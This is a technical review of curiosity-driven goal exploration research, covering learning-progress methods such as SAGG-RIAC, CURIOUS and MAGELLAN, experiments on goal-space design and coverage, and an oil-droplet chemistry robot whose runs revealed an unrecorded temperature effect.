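In Minecraft, an agent that acts at random has a 0.04% chance of finding the pickaxe in an episode, compared with around 10% for an agent that aims for different positions in the arena. Aiming to move the pickaxe breaks a block around 1% of the time, and aiming at the blocks leads to the cart about 8% of the time. Forestier and colleagues published curves for two agents that followed the same rule but, through luck, discovered the cart at different times, one after 14,000 episodes and the other after 26,000.

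Six agents are too few to show how much the timing usually varies. The order is less surprising, because the environment largely determines which skill can come next. A stick can't move until the hand grips it, and the cart is behind the blocks. The rule gives a skill more practice once it starts to improve, without the designer having to say when.

Progress on objects outside the agent's control stayed at or near zero. It was exactly zero for the static objects in the simulation and three flowers in Minecraft, because nothing the agent did changed the result. It was very low but nonzero for the simulated cat and dog, because they sometimes wandered closer to the target by chance and sometimes farther away, and these differences mostly canceled out over many attempts.

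Interest also depends on how the designer measures outcomes. On the physical robot, progress with the hand stayed high instead of rising and fading. Forestier and colleagues think this is because the robot's goals were whole trajectories instead of final positions. There are far more trajectories to learn, and many are about equally learnable, so the robot could keep making progress with the hand for a very long time. When they switched the simulated agents' goals from final positions to trajectories, interest in the hand was higher and interest in every object took longer to fall.

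### The strategic student

Manuel Lopes and Oudeyer studied the theory behind such rules in 2012 by imagining a student with several topics to learn and a limited amount of time. The student wants the highest possible average mark. If $f_i(n_i)$ is the mark in topic $i$ after $n_i$ hours of study, the problem with $N$ topics and $T$ hours is to choose the hours so as to

$$\text{maximise } \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i(n_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i=1}^{N} n_i = T.$$

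Suppose the first three hours of algebra would add 40, 20 and 10 marks, and the first three hours of history would add 30, 20 and 10. With four hours available, the student should spend each hour on the topic where it adds the most marks. This puts two hours into each topic and adds 110 marks in total. Choosing hour by hour gives the best result whenever the topics are independent and each further hour on a topic adds no more than the one before.

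Always choosing the largest immediate gain can fail when a topic has a slow start. Suppose that Greek adds nothing for the first two hours and 90 marks in the third. Three hours of Greek and one of algebra would earn 130 marks, but a student who used this strategy would never begin Greek.

A real learner also doesn't know in advance how much it will improve in the next hour. Lopes and Oudeyer's algorithm treats the choice of topic as a bandit problem and estimates progress from results as they come in, using recent gains to predict future ones. This is reasonable for a skill that is improving steadily, but it can't predict progress on a skill that hasn't started to improve. The random choices in SAGG-RIAC and AMB partly make up for this.

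In Forestier and colleagues' simulation, an agent that practised only with a toy would probably never move it, but an agent that practises with the stick eventually moves the toy by accident. The toys are like Greek in the student problem, except that practice on another topic can start progress on them. The simple version of the student problem leaves out this kind of help because it gives each topic a separate learning curve.

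*Active learning and artificial curiosity*, a page on Oudeyer's website, describes a broader version in which the learner decides what, how and when to learn, and possibly from whom. In the exam version, the student takes the list of topics and the aim of a high average as given, and decides only how to divide the time.

Some evidence suggests that people also choose activities this way. *Curiosity and Metacognition* (Desvaux, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which participants were free to choose what to practise. In a 2021 study by Ten and colleagues, people used information about their own competence to avoid easy tasks, and the models that best fitted their choices included learning progress. Oudeyer co-wrote both the review and the 2021 study, and the idea that learning progress is rewarding in itself comes largely from his group.

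### CURIOUS: returning to a lost skill

SAGG-RIAC and AMB agents learn by storing past attempts and reusing the closest ones. In their survey of autotelic agents, Colas and colleagues note that these methods often generalise poorly and can't easily handle inputs such as images. Neural networks can do better at both, but they can lose an old skill while training on a new one, so an agent that uses them has more reason to track falling competence.

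In *CURIOUS*, Colas, Fournier and colleagues (2018) trained a single network to control a simulated robot arm at a table with two cubes. The agent had four kinds of goal, which they call modules: reach a point with the gripper, push a cube to a spot on the table, lift a cube to a point in space, and stack one cube on the other. As in AMB, the agent uses learning progress to choose a module and then draws a target within it at random.

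The agent spends 10% of its episodes testing itself on randomly chosen modules. Its competence at a module is its success rate over the last 300 tests, and its learning progress, $LP$, is the difference between that rate and the rate over the 300 tests before. With $N$ modules, the probability of practising module $i$ is

$$p_i = \frac{\epsilon}{N} + (1-\epsilon)\frac{|LP_i|}{\sum_j |LP_j|},$$

where $\epsilon$, the share of random choices, is 0.4. Suppose that success has risen by 30 percentage points in reaching and by 10 in pushing, and has not changed in the other two modules. The agent will then practise reaching 55% of the time, pushing 25%, and lifting and stacking 10% each.

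The same probabilities also determine what the agent learns from past experience. During training, the agent can take a movement the arm made while trying to reach a point and calculate the reward it would have earned if the goal had been to push a cube. A module with high progress gets a larger share of these replayed experiences as well as more practice.

In the five runs that Colas and colleagues plotted, the agents always learned reaching first and pushing second. The order of lifting and stacking varied, and some agents learned them at the same time. A few early successes in one module raised its measured progress, so the agent practised it more and had more successes. Chance can therefore influence which skill an agent pursues first. In every run, though, the agent chose from the same seven modules. These were the four above and three impossible ones, which involved pushing cubes beyond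 the arm's reach.

In one run, the agent's success at lifting fell after about 80,000 episodes, although nothing in the environment had changed. The fall increased the absolute value of its learning progress, and the agent went back to practising lifting.

To test this response, Colas and colleagues gave agents four modules, one of which was pushing the second cube. After about 237,500 episodes, they shifted the agents' perception of that cube by 0.05 units, which is also the largest distance from a target that still counts as a success. Over ten trials, agents that followed learning progress took an average of 43,000 episodes to regain 95% of their earlier performance, 45% fewer than the 78,000 needed by agents that chose modules at random.

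Colas and colleagues sum up their instruction to the agent as "do whatever you want, but be curious". In the experiments, the agent could choose only among modules they had defined by hand, which they describe as scaffolding for their studies. They also wrote the rule for drawing targets inside a module, and suggested that future agents could learn how to choose these targets with a method like SAGG-RIAC.

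### MAGELLAN: predicting progress from the wording of a goal

CURIOUS can keep a separate success rate for each module because it has only a few modules. Keeping one for each goal becomes impractical with thousands of goals, because the agent tries each goal too rarely. With 25,000 goals and 500,000 episodes, for example, it can try each goal only 20 times on average. Designers can sort the goals into groups and measure progress for each group, but they have to know beforehand which goals belong together. They can also test the agent regularly on every goal, but that can take more time than the practice itself.

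In *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025), a language model predicts progress instead. The agent is itself a small language model (248 million parameters) that acts in a text-based world called Little-Zoo. It might read the goal "Grow lion" and a list of what is in the scene, such as water, a carrot seed, a baby lion and a baby cow. To grow the lion, it has to water the seed, feed the grown carrot to the cow and then feed the grown cow to the lion.

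A second copy of the language model learns to estimate the agent's chance of success from the text of the goal and the scene. It trains on the results of the agent's last 5,000 episodes. The program also keeps older versions of this estimator. If $C_{\text{now}}(g)$ is the current estimate for goal $g$ and $C_{\text{old}}(g)$ is the estimate from the oldest stored version, the predicted learning progress is

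$$|C_{\text{now}}(g) - C_{\text{old}}(g)|.$$

If the old version of the estimator gives the agent a 20% chance of growing a carrot and the current version gives it 60%, the predicted progress is 0.4. The agent needn't have tried that exact goal, because the estimator learns to represent similar goals in similar ways, so success with tomatoes can raise its estimate for carrots. At first, the agent chooses all its goals at random. The random share then falls to 20%, and the agent chooses the rest with probability proportional to predicted progress.

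Gaven and colleagues built the set of goals themselves. They began with six pieces of furniture, six plants, six herbivores, six carnivores and water, which makes 25 things. A goal combines one of two instructions (grasp or grow), one thing to act on and four things in the scene:

$$2 \times 25 \times 25^4 = 19{,}531{,}250$$

About 92% of these goals are impossible, such as growing a desk or grasping a rabbit that isn't there. Another 7.5% only require the agent to grasp something, which leaves fewer than one goal in 200 for growing plants or animals. Gaven and colleagues found that random exploration in the full set would take too long to find goals the agent could make progress on, so they trained it on a sample with a different mix: 80% impossible, 16% grasping, 3.2% growing plants, 0.7% growing herbivores and 0.1% growing carnivores. In a sample of 25,000 goals, about 30 involve growing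 a carnivore.

Gaven and colleagues trained agents for 500,000 episodes with each of eight random seeds. MAGELLAN was the only method without expert-defined groups to reach at least 90% success in all four categories of possible goals. Agents that tracked progress separately for each goal never mastered growing carnivores, because they had to discover progress again for each goal.

A version with expert-defined groups learned faster than MAGELLAN. Its designers had sorted the possible goals into the four categories and put all the impossible ones in a fifth group. When this agent chose at random, it chose among the five groups, so it picked an impossible goal only about one time in five. MAGELLAN chose at random from the whole sample, where four in five goals were impossible, and had to learn from its own failures which ones they were.

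MAGELLAN's predictions of the success rate on goals the agent had never practised were off by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.09 for the expert groups and 0.53 for the method that tracked each goal separately. That last method assigned every new goal a success rate of zero. MAGELLAN's average error was highest on unfamiliar carnivores, at 0.30, and it tended to overestimate the agent's ability there.

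The language model's general knowledge was not enough to produce these results. Before training, its internal representations did not visibly group the goals. When Gaven and colleagues kept those representations fixed and trained only a small network on top of them, the agents got no further than growing plants. With full training, the estimator learned to group even the impossible goals by what was missing from the scene, such as water.

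In a final test, the experimenters interrupted training at ten points and replaced every goal with an unfamiliar one of the same general kind. When the agent had been making progress on carnivore goals, MAGELLAN generalised to the new carnivore goals, and the agent continued about as well as the version with expert groups. When the agent had not been making progress on any goals, MAGELLAN had nothing to carry over, and the version with expert groups found new sources of progress sooner. Gaven and colleagues describe this as adaptation to an "evolving" goal space, although the agent had no part in changing it.

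## What do the agent's choices contribute, and what does the designed space contribute?

When a goal exploration agent learns to use a tool, some of the credit belongs to its own choices and some to the people who built its goal space. Researchers can partly separate the two by changing either the goal space or the rule for choosing goals while keeping the other fixed, so that any difference in the results comes from the one they changed. Forestier and colleagues made both kinds of comparison in their three tool-use environments, though they did not always change one thing at a time.

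### Six kinds of agent and one measure

Within each environment, all the agents have the same body and the same number of attempts: 100,000 in the two-dimensional simulation, 40,000 in Minecraft and 20,000 on the physical robot. They differ in how they decide what to try:

- AMB agents choose an object by learning progress, then a random target for it.
- RMB agents choose both the object and the target at random.
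- Single-goal-space agents always choose targets for the one object the experimenters most wanted moved, which is the magnetic toy, the cart or the ball.
- Hand-made-curriculum agents practise objects in an order the experimenters wrote, from easiest to hardest, and skip the distractors. In the simulation they spend 20,000 attempts each on the hand, the magnetic stick, the magnetic toy, the Velcro stick and the Velcro toy.
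- Flat-goal-space agents choose random targets that specify every object at once.
- Random-movement agents have no goals.

To compare them, Forestier and colleagues measured coverage. They divided the range of each object's final positions into a grid and calculated the share of cells where the object had ended up at least once. In the simulation, each object's grid has 100 × 100 cells, so an agent that has left the tip of a stick in 6,100 different cells scores 61%. For the cart, they counted the different final positions.

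The researchers ran each kind of agent 100 times in the simulation. In Minecraft they ran AMB and RMB 42 times each and the others 20 times each. The physical robot was slower, so they did fewer runs with it: 23 of AMB, 16 of RMB, 12 of the hand-made curriculum, 8 of the flat space and 6 each of the other two. The table gives the median coverage at the end of the runs.

| Object | Random movement | Single goal space | Flat goal space | RMB | AMB | Hand-made curriculum |
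|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Simulation: magnetic stick | 0% | 0% | 11% | 36% | 61% | 67% |
| Simulation: magnetic toy | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3% | 3% |
| Minecraft: pickaxe | 6% | 7% | 15% | 35% | 45% | 51% |
| Minecraft: cart (positions) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 162 | 360 | 787 |
| Robot: left joystick | 4.7% | 3.3% | 0.1% | 18% | 22% | 26% |
| Robot: right joystick | 0.9% | 0.4% | 0% | 11% | 18% | 17% |
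| Robot: ball | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.0% | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| Robot: sound | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.1% | 2.8% | 1.6% |

The table omits the robot's hand because goals made little difference there. Random movement covered 24% of the hand's grid, and AMB covered 23%. Goals help with objects that few movements affect.

### Changing the rule for choosing

AMB and RMB have the same goal space and pursue targets in the same way, so comparing them isolates the effect of choosing objects by learning progress, as AMB does. In the simulation, this raised median coverage of the magnetic stick from 36% to 61%. The difference was consistent, with the middle half of runs between 33% and 39% for RMB and between 57% and 65% for AMB. AMB also covered significantly more than RMB for every Minecraft object that agents could affect and, on the robot, for both joysticks, the ball, the light and the sound.

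But most of the advantage in the simulation depends on the ten objects that the agent can't affect. When Forestier and colleagues removed these distractors, RMB explored about as well as AMB. Adding them lowered RMB's coverage but did not significantly lower AMB's. With all 15 objects, an RMB agent aims at the magnetic stick in one attempt out of 15, or about 6,700 times in a run, compared with about 20,000 times when there are only five objects, which is as often as an agent with the hand-made curriculum. In this environment, learning progress mainly keeps the agent from wasting attempts on distractors. An engineer who knew which objects were useless could get a similar benefit by deleting them from the goal space.

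The hand-made curriculum shows what an engineer can achieve with more knowledge of the task. Its median was slightly higher than AMB's for the magnetic stick, and higher for every object in Minecraft. The largest gap was for the cart, which ended up in 787 different positions with the curriculum and 360 with AMB. On the robot, AMB did significantly better than the curriculum with the right joystick and the sound. The median difference for the joystick was only one percentage point. For the sound, the medians were about 28 and 16 cells out of 1,000.

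AMB agents did roughly as well as agents that followed a good hand-made curriculum, though not reliably better. Nobody had to write a curriculum for the AMB agents, but both kinds of agent used the same modular goal space.

Coverage can also overstate an agent's ability, because a position counts even if the agent reached it by luck and couldn't reach it again. Forestier and colleagues therefore tested the trained Minecraft agents on 800 targets for the pickaxe and 1,000 for the cart. An attempt succeeded if the object ended within 0.05 of the target on a scale from −1 to 1.

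| Agent | Pickaxe targets reached (median) | Cart targets reached (median) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hand-made curriculum | 49% | 17% |
| AMB | 45% | 11% |
| RMB | 40% | 9% |
| Single goal space | not tested | 0% |

Many of the pickaxe targets were impossible, so no agent could have scored close to 100%. AMB beat RMB on the pickaxe (p < 0.01). On the cart, the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.09). Forestier and colleagues suggest that the lack of a clear difference there may be due to randomness in the environment. So there is stronger evidence that choosing by learning progress widens exploration than that it improves control of the hardest object. The curriculum's lead over AMB was not significant on either test.

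### Why practising only the target fails

The single-goal-space agents had the worst schedule. They did no better than agents that moved at random, even though an engineer who wants a robot to move a ball might reasonably tell it to practise moving the ball. These agents never moved the toy in the simulation or the cart in Minecraft.

This happens because the agent searches its memory for the past attempt that left the toy closest to the target, then varies that attempt's movements. If the toy has never moved, every past attempt left it equally far from the target, so the search ends in a tie and the agent varies movements that have nothing to do with the toy.

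An agent that also has goals for other objects can get started through a series of accidents, like the one described earlier that leads from the hand to the stick and the toy. The physical robot has a longer chain:

- Random movements of the arm move the left joystick about 2.9% of the time.
- Attempts to move the left joystick also move the right one about 3.3% of the time.
- Attempts to move the right joystick move the toy robot about 23% of the time.

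An agent that pursued goals for the hand or the left joystick, or moved at random, would very rarely move the toy robot directly. An agent with a goal for each object has to discover only one step at a time by chance. In Minecraft, an agent that acts at random has to avoid the water, pick up the pickaxe and break a block within the same ten seconds. It succeeds in about one episode in 400,000, which is ten times the number of episodes in a whole run. In 800,000 random episodes, it never moved the cart.

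Having more goals doesn't help at every step. When the robot tried to reach a hand position, it moved the left joystick only 0.2% of the time, much less often than when it moved at random. An engineer might have cut the left joystick from the goal space as useless because it controls nothing, but practising with it helps the robot find the right joystick, which does control something.

These chains of accidents involve both the agent's choices and the designer's. The agent decides to keep practising with the stick once the stick starts to move. It can do this only because the designer defined a separate set of goals for the stick. Agents with a single goal space also observe the stick's position, but this makes no difference because they never aim to change it.

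### Changing the goal space

The flat agents have goals that involve all the right objects, but they still did badly. In the simulation, they covered 11% of the magnetic stick's grid, compared with about 60% for AMB, and their median coverage for the toy was zero. In Minecraft, AMB and RMB both covered significantly more than the flat agents for every object (p < 0.001).

On the physical robot, flat goals were worse than no goals. Random movement covered 4.7% of the left joystick's grid and flat goals covered 0.1%. Forestier and colleagues point out that a flat goal may be impossible, for example if it requires pushing one toy left and another right in a single attempt. The search through memory probably suffers as well, because the distance between a flat target and a past attempt includes the cat, the dog and everything else. The closest attempt may be one in which the cat happened to wander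 to the right place.

Dividing the space into objects may not account for all of the roughly 50-percentage-point difference in coverage between AMB agents and flat agents. The flat agents also don't use learning progress, and they vary past movements differently.

AMB and RMB use stepping-stone preserving mutation, the method described earlier for tool use. It varies a past movement only from the moment the target object began to move, whereas flat agents vary the whole movement.

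To find out how much this matters, Forestier and colleagues ran AMB agents in the simulation with each kind of variation. By the end of the runs, the results were:

| AMB agents | Keep the start of the movement | Vary the whole movement |
|---|---:|---:|
| Attempts at the stick that moved it | 95% | 7% |
| Attempts at the toy that moved it | 53% | 0.9% |
| Median coverage of the stick | 62% | 13% |
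| Median coverage of the toy | 3% | 0% |
| Highest coverage of the toy in any run | 60% | 0.5% |

AMB agents that vary the whole movement still have a modular goal space and choose objects by learning progress, but their median coverage of the stick is 13%, barely higher than the flat agents' 11%. So in this simulation, dividing the space into objects and choosing among them achieved little unless the program could also preserve the part of a movement that picks up the stick.

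This protection depends on the modular space, because the program needs a specified target object before it can check when that object moved. A flat goal concerns 15 objects, several of which may move at different times. The designer's and the agent's contributions therefore can't be added together. Choosing a stick is worthwhile for the agent because of the careful variation, which the designer's division into objects makes possible.

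The method is also built on an assumption about tools, that whatever the agent does before an object moves is preparation worth keeping. The agents didn't discover this assumption, though it is a sensible one for gripping a stick or reaching a joystick. In the simulation, it made a larger difference to coverage of the stick than the choice between AMB and RMB did.

Even with the careful variation, the toy remained hard to move. At least a quarter of AMB agents had coverage of about zero, while others reached up to 60%. The hand-made curriculum had nearly the same spread, so a better order of practice would not have eliminated luck.

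Forestier and colleagues tested a smaller change to the goal space, describing each object by its path instead of its final position. They compared the two in the simulation, where an object's final position is enough to tell whether it has moved. AMB agents with final-position goals covered slightly more of the stick's grid. For the toy, the medians were similar, but results varied more with final-position goals, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points compared with 8.6 for paths.

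Their explanation is that goals about paths make the agent try more varied movements, so it finds difficult objects more often. It then explores the objects' final positions more slowly because there are so many different paths to try. A designer who chooses path goals therefore accepts slower progress later in return for a better chance of the first discovery, and the agent has no part in that choice.

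### Choosing goals and choosing movements

The experiments on SAGG-RIAC by Baranes and Oudeyer come closer to a clean separation. The robot either chooses goals in the designed space or chooses movements directly, and it makes the choice either at random or according to progress. This gives four methods:

| | Choose at random | Choose by progress |
|---|---|---|
| Choose movements | Motor babbling | RIAC, which follows progress in prediction |
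| Choose goals | Random goals | SAGG-RIAC, which follows progress in competence |

For the simulated arm, Baranes and Oudeyer tested each method by having the arm try to move its hand to 100 points spread evenly over the area within its reach. The score was the average distance by which the hand missed. They repeated each experiment 15 times.

In the first experiment, the goal space was a rectangle of 50 by 100 units, and an arm with 15 joints could reach most of it. Both methods that chose goals did better than both methods that chose movements, so an arm that picked goals at random still got most of the benefit of using goals. SAGG-RIAC, which chose goals by learning progress, did better still because random selection kept returning to places the arm had already mastered. Choosing by progress can therefore help even when few goals are impossible.

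Among the methods that chose movements, RIAC did worse than simple babbling. It followed progress through a space with 30 dimensions, 15 for the arm's joint positions and 15 for their changes. The same basic idea worked in the two-dimensional goal space that the designers had supplied.

In a larger rectangle of 500 by 1,000 units, the arm could reach less than 1% of the space. Random goals stopped working because the arm spent most of its time on targets it couldn't reach. SAGG-RIAC was the only one of the four methods that learned efficiently.

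The agent chose where to aim, but it had help from the designers, who decided when it should stop trying. In the smaller spaces, the arm could travel up to one and a half times the distance to a target. At two units per movement, a target 500 units away could use up 375 movements. For the large space, Baranes and Oudeyer added a rule that ended an attempt when several rounds of local exploration in a row had brought the hand no closer.

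SAGG-RIAC also does less well when the space of targets is very large. In a space of 500 by 1,000, it overtook motor babbling only after 10,000 small movements, compared with 5,000 in smaller spaces. In spaces of 1,000 by 2,000 and 1,500 by 3,000, it did worse than babbling. If nearly every target is impossible, the agent finds too few places where it makes progress to guide its choice of targets.

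Further experiments used a rectangle of 150 by 300 and arms with 7, 15 or 30 joints. The arm segments were either equal in length or shorter towards the hand, roughly as in a human arm. With seven joints, motor babbling did better than random goals for much of the run, because an arm that simple is easier to learn by moving at random and most random goals were out of reach. With 15 or 30 joints, both goal-choosing methods did better than both movement-choosing methods. SAGG-RIAC had the lowest errors in every case that Baranes and Oudeyer describe in detail. With 15 joints, its lead was statistically significant after 200,000 movements (p = 0.002).

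The choice of goals mattered more for the four-legged robot, whose goal space was far larger than the area it could reach. After 10,000 attempts, the robots that chose movements rather than goals had stayed within about 5 units of the starting point forwards or backwards and about 2.5 units sideways. Choosing goals at random extended this range only slightly. With SAGG-RIAC, the robot covered almost twice the range forwards and backwards and reached as far as 7.5 units sideways.

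On a test with 100 goals spread over the area the agent could reach, SAGG-RIAC was ahead of the other three methods after 1,000 attempts. Choosing goals at random took longer to show a benefit, but by the end it too had produced significantly smaller errors than choosing movements.

The fishing robot is less informative about choice, because Baranes and Oudeyer compared SAGG-RIAC only with motor babbling. Over ten repetitions, SAGG-RIAC had significantly smaller errors after 1,000 casts that touched the water. It also sent the float to a large part of the reachable area that babbling missed. Without a robot that chose random goals, the comparison cannot separate the effect of choosing goals by learning progress from the effect of having goals at all.

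The fishing robot's errors rose a little after about 6,000 casts. It had found new ways of casting to spots it could already hit, and for a while its model mixed up the old and new ways. Exploring more widely can therefore make a robot temporarily less accurate.

Across the arm experiments, the value of choosing goals by progress depends on how much of the designer's space the arm can reach. If it can reach most of the space, random goals already work well, and choosing by progress improves on them. If most of the space is out of reach, random goals may be worse than babbling, and choosing by progress can compensate up to a point. The experimenters varied the reachable share themselves by changing the size of the rectangle.

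### Replacing the engineered space with a learned one

All these spaces consist of measurements that somebody picked. Researchers can test how much the hand-picked measurements contribute by replacing them with ones that a program learns from pictures and keeping everything else the same.

Péré, Sigaud and colleagues did this in *Unsupervised Learning of Goal Spaces for Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration* (2018) with a simulated seven-joint arm. The arm could move a ball in one environment and move and turn an arrow in the other. The object stuck to the tip of the arm on contact.

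Before the agents with learned spaces began exploring, a program learned to compress each of 10,000 small pictures of the object in different places into a short list of numbers. The arm then made 100 random movements, followed by 5,000 further attempts, most of them aimed at goals. Each goal was a point in the space of compressed pictures, and the agent measured its success by compressing a picture of the result and calculating its distance from that point.

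For comparison, other agents used an engineered space of the object's coordinates, plus its angle for the arrow. A third group moved at random. All the agents with goals chose them at random, without using learning progress, so the experiment tests the goal space, not their ability to choose goals well.

Péré and colleagues wanted to measure how evenly the agents explored as well as how far. They divided the outcomes into cells and compared the share of the agent's results in each cell, $E(i)$, with the share under perfectly even coverage of everything physically possible, $A(i)$:

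$$\text{KLC} = \sum_i E(i)\,\log\frac{E(i)}{A(i)}$$

Suppose there are four possible cells, so $A(i)$ is ¼ for each. A lower score is better. An agent that always leaves the ball in the same cell scores log 4, or about 1.39. One that divides its results equally between two cells scores log 2, or about 0.69, and one that uses all four equally scores 0.

They tried five ways of compressing the pictures and ran each version five times. When the program could use ten numbers per picture, four of the five methods explored about as well as the engineered space or better, and much better than random movement. One method used a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct pictures. In one pair of runs with the ball, an agent using this method found about 2,400 movements that moved the ball, while an agent with the engineered space found about 1,600.

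Part of this advantage seems to come from a mismatch between the space and the arm. The pictures showed the ball anywhere in a square, but the arm could only move it within a circle inside the square. Some random goals were therefore out of reach, and aiming at them pushed the arm towards the edge of what it could do. Péré and colleagues argue that such goals are more common when the space uses ten numbers, because two are enough to describe the ball's position. When they allowed only two, the variational autoencoder's results with the ball got worse.

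The fifth method, a more elaborate version of the variational autoencoder, did badly in both environments. Agents using it rarely moved the ball, and when they did, they moved it to places that were close together. A learned goal space is therefore not necessarily useful.

The four successes suggest that hand-written coordinates matter less than one might expect. But the experimenters still contributed much to these successes through how they made the pictures. They placed the object at random positions, and the arrow also at random angles, and they left the arm out, so the pictures differed only in what the engineered space would have measured. A program that learns to compress such pictures is likely to learn something equivalent to the coordinates.

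In *Intrinsically Motivated Exploration of Learned Goal Spaces*, Laversanne-Finot, Péré and Oudeyer (2021) made the test harder by adding a second ball that moved at random and that the arm couldn't control. They measured coverage by dividing the possible positions of the movable ball into 900 cells, about 80% of which the arm could reach. They ran each kind of agent 20 times, for 10,000 attempts each time.

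Agents with engineered goal spaces and agents with learned ones both covered much more than agents that moved at random (p < 0.01). Laversanne-Finot and colleagues describe the results for the two kinds of goal space as similar, although their test gave p = 0.04, which usually counts as a significant difference.

The next experiment used a physical arm with six joints that could push a tennis ball around an arena. This time, one group of agents received no pictures in advance. They moved at random for 2,000 attempts, learned a goal space from the pictures they had collected, and used it for the remaining 3,000. They explored as slowly as the random agents during the first stage, and their coverage began to rise faster when they switched to goals. Agents that had learned their goal space beforehand, from a separate set of pictures, did at least as well as agents with the engineered goal space.

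Both kinds of agent did better than random movement, but by less than in simulation. Laversanne-Finot and colleagues suggest that this was because the ball was too easy to move and the motors were imprecise. There were 8 to 14 runs of each kind.

The engineered space was meant to show the upper limit of what a learned one could achieve. *Autonomous Goal Exploration Using Learned Goal Spaces for Visuomotor Skill Acquisition* (Laversanne-Finot, Péré and Oudeyer, 2019), an earlier account of the robot experiment, explains why the engineered space may have fallen short. The ball moved roughly in a circle, so the researchers described its position by its angle and its distance from the centre. If the ball is at 1 degree and the target is at 359 degrees, they are only 2 degrees apart, but the program calculates a difference of 358. The agent would then discard a nearly perfect attempt for a much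 worse one. The tracking program could also report a false position when the arm hid the ball.

A learned space that matches this engineered one therefore matches a design with known faults. In the 2019 account, all the runs of each learned version also used the same learned space, so the evidence is less varied than one might expect from the number of runs. Laversanne-Finot and colleagues report that other learned spaces gave similar results in preliminary tests.

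Together, the experiments with pictures suggest that having a suitable goal space matters a great deal, and that whether an engineer wrote its coordinates by hand matters less. The physical robot that collected its own pictures depended least on its designers, but they still chose a camera view of an arena with one movable ball and decided that a goal would be a picture of the final scene.

### Coverage in the designer's own units

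Every score in these experiments uses measurements that the experimenters chose. Forestier and colleagues counted only final positions, even when the agents' goals were whole paths, so an agent that found a hundred routes to the same spot got credit for one cell. They also counted each object separately, so a flat agent that found an unusual arrangement of two toys got no credit for the combination.

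Baranes and Oudeyer tested SAGG-RIAC in a similar way, taking their 100 test points for the arm from the reachable part of the same space in which it had set its goals. Learning to swing its hand quickly through a point, or to reach the point in two different postures, would not have raised the arm's score.

Learning the goal space from pictures doesn't remove this restriction. The agents in the two picture-based studies could aim for anything their compressed pictures represented, but the experimenters graded them on where the ball or arrow ended up. Péré and colleagues say that their measure reflects "what the experimenter considers to be a good exploration distribution".

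Coverage of a predefined grid is a fair measure of how quickly an agent fills a space, and comparing agents requires a common scale. But scores of 61% and 0% both measure only how much of the designer's grid an agent reached. If an agent had come up with a goal that the grid didn't represent, its score would have stayed the same, or fallen because it used attempts on that goal.

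## Can an agent with a fixed outcome space find something its designer did not foresee?

A fixed outcome space limits what an agent can aim for, but it doesn't limit what happens when the agent tries. A robot that can only aim for final positions of a ball might still do something its designer had never thought of. Four kinds of surprise are possible:

- **Unexpected route:** the agent reaches a target in a way the designer hadn't thought of, for example by bouncing the ball off a wall.
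- **Unexpected reach:** the agent can reach more of the space than the designer thought, or less, or a different part of it.
- **Unmeasured property:** something happens that the outcome vector doesn't record, and a person notices it. The ball might squeak whenever it rolls over one part of the table.
- **New kind of goal:** the agent starts to aim for something that the space can't express, such as making the ball squeak.

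The four-legged robot is an example of unexpected reach, since even its designers didn't know its range. For the other kinds, it is easier to show that nobody programmed a result than that nobody expected it. Researchers seldom write down their expectations beforehand, and they may have hoped for a result that the program didn't guarantee.

### Oil droplets and an unrecorded temperature

*A curious formulation robot enables the discovery of a novel protocell behavior* (Grizou, Points and colleagues, 2020) gives the clearest example of an unforeseen discovery. It describes a chemistry robot that experiments with oil droplets in water. The droplets can move, divide and merge without an outside push, so chemists study them as simple models of early cells. The robot mixes four oils, puts four droplets of the mixture in a dish of soapy solution and films them for 90 seconds.

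The policy parameters are the proportions of the four oils. The outcome has two dimensions, the droplets' average speed and the average number of droplets in the dish. The researchers chose these because simple organisms also move and multiply. The program draws its targets at random, without using learning progress, and uses its earlier results to predict which mixture is most likely to hit each one.

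Grizou and colleagues ran the program three times, with 1,000 experiments per run, and expected similar results. But in the third run, no droplets moved faster than 5 millimetres per second. The team checked the chemicals, the robot and the tracking software, and decided that the most likely cause was a change in room temperature. Nobody had recorded or controlled the temperature in these runs or in earlier published work on the same droplets.

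The researchers, not the program, recognised the anomaly. Temperature was neither a policy parameter nor part of the outcome. The program also started each run without data, so during the third run it had no results from earlier runs that could have shown a change.

The researchers repeated the experiment at two controlled temperatures to find out whether the program had at least made the effect visible. They compared goal exploration with a search that tried random mixtures, again with three runs of 1,000 experiments each. The table gives the average number of experiments per run in which the droplets moved faster than 3 millimetres per second.

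| Temperature | Goal exploration | Random mixtures |
|---|---:|---:|
| 22.6 °C | 93 | 19 |
| 27.0 °C | 395 | 29 |

The difference between temperatures was significant with goal exploration (p = 0.005) but not with random mixtures (p = 0.22). At 27 °C, goal exploration covered about 73% of the observable space, compared with 22.5% for random mixtures, and produced as much variety in 128 experiments as random mixtures did in 1,000.

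Goal exploration probably made the temperature effect more likely to be discovered, because its fall of about 300 fast experiments is much easier to notice than random search's fall of about 10. But Grizou and colleagues go too far in concluding that a random search could not have revealed the effect on the same budget. Random mixtures also produced fewer fast droplets in the cooler room, and three runs are too few to rule out a real difference. A chemist who already suspected temperature could also have tested a few fast mixtures directly.

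People also designed the follow-up. They tested 25 mixtures between 20 and 30 °C and could usually infer the temperature to within a degree from the droplets' behaviour. They then filmed one mixture for 15 minutes at a time. The droplets sped up, slowed down and sped up again, and both peaks in speed came earlier and were higher at higher temperatures. Chemical analysis linked the first peak to one oil dissolving quickly and the second mainly to another oil breaking down.

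The robot could not have aimed for two peaks in speed, because its outcome space included speed only as an average over 90 seconds. Grizou and colleagues acknowledge that designing the space themselves "potentially introduces human bias that can limit possible discoveries". The temperature effect was not among the properties measured. The robot produced the evidence by pursuing its targets, but only the researchers could interpret it.

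### Stages that nobody scheduled

The tool-using robots learned their skills in an order that nobody had scheduled. In *Self-organization of early vocal development in infants and machines*, Moulin-Frier, Nguyen and Oudeyer (2014) used goal exploration to look for a similar effect in how infants learn to make speech sounds. Their agent controls a simulated human vocal tract. Each sound lasts 800 milliseconds and depends on 18 numbers, two successive settings for each of nine controls, such as jaw height and air pressure.

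The outcome has six dimensions. In each of two short time windows, the program checks whether there is a voiced sound and measures its first two formants, which are peaks in the frequency spectrum that help listeners tell vowels apart. The agent chooses targets in this space with a version of SAGG-RIAC that, unlike the original, gives almost no weight to regions where competence is falling.

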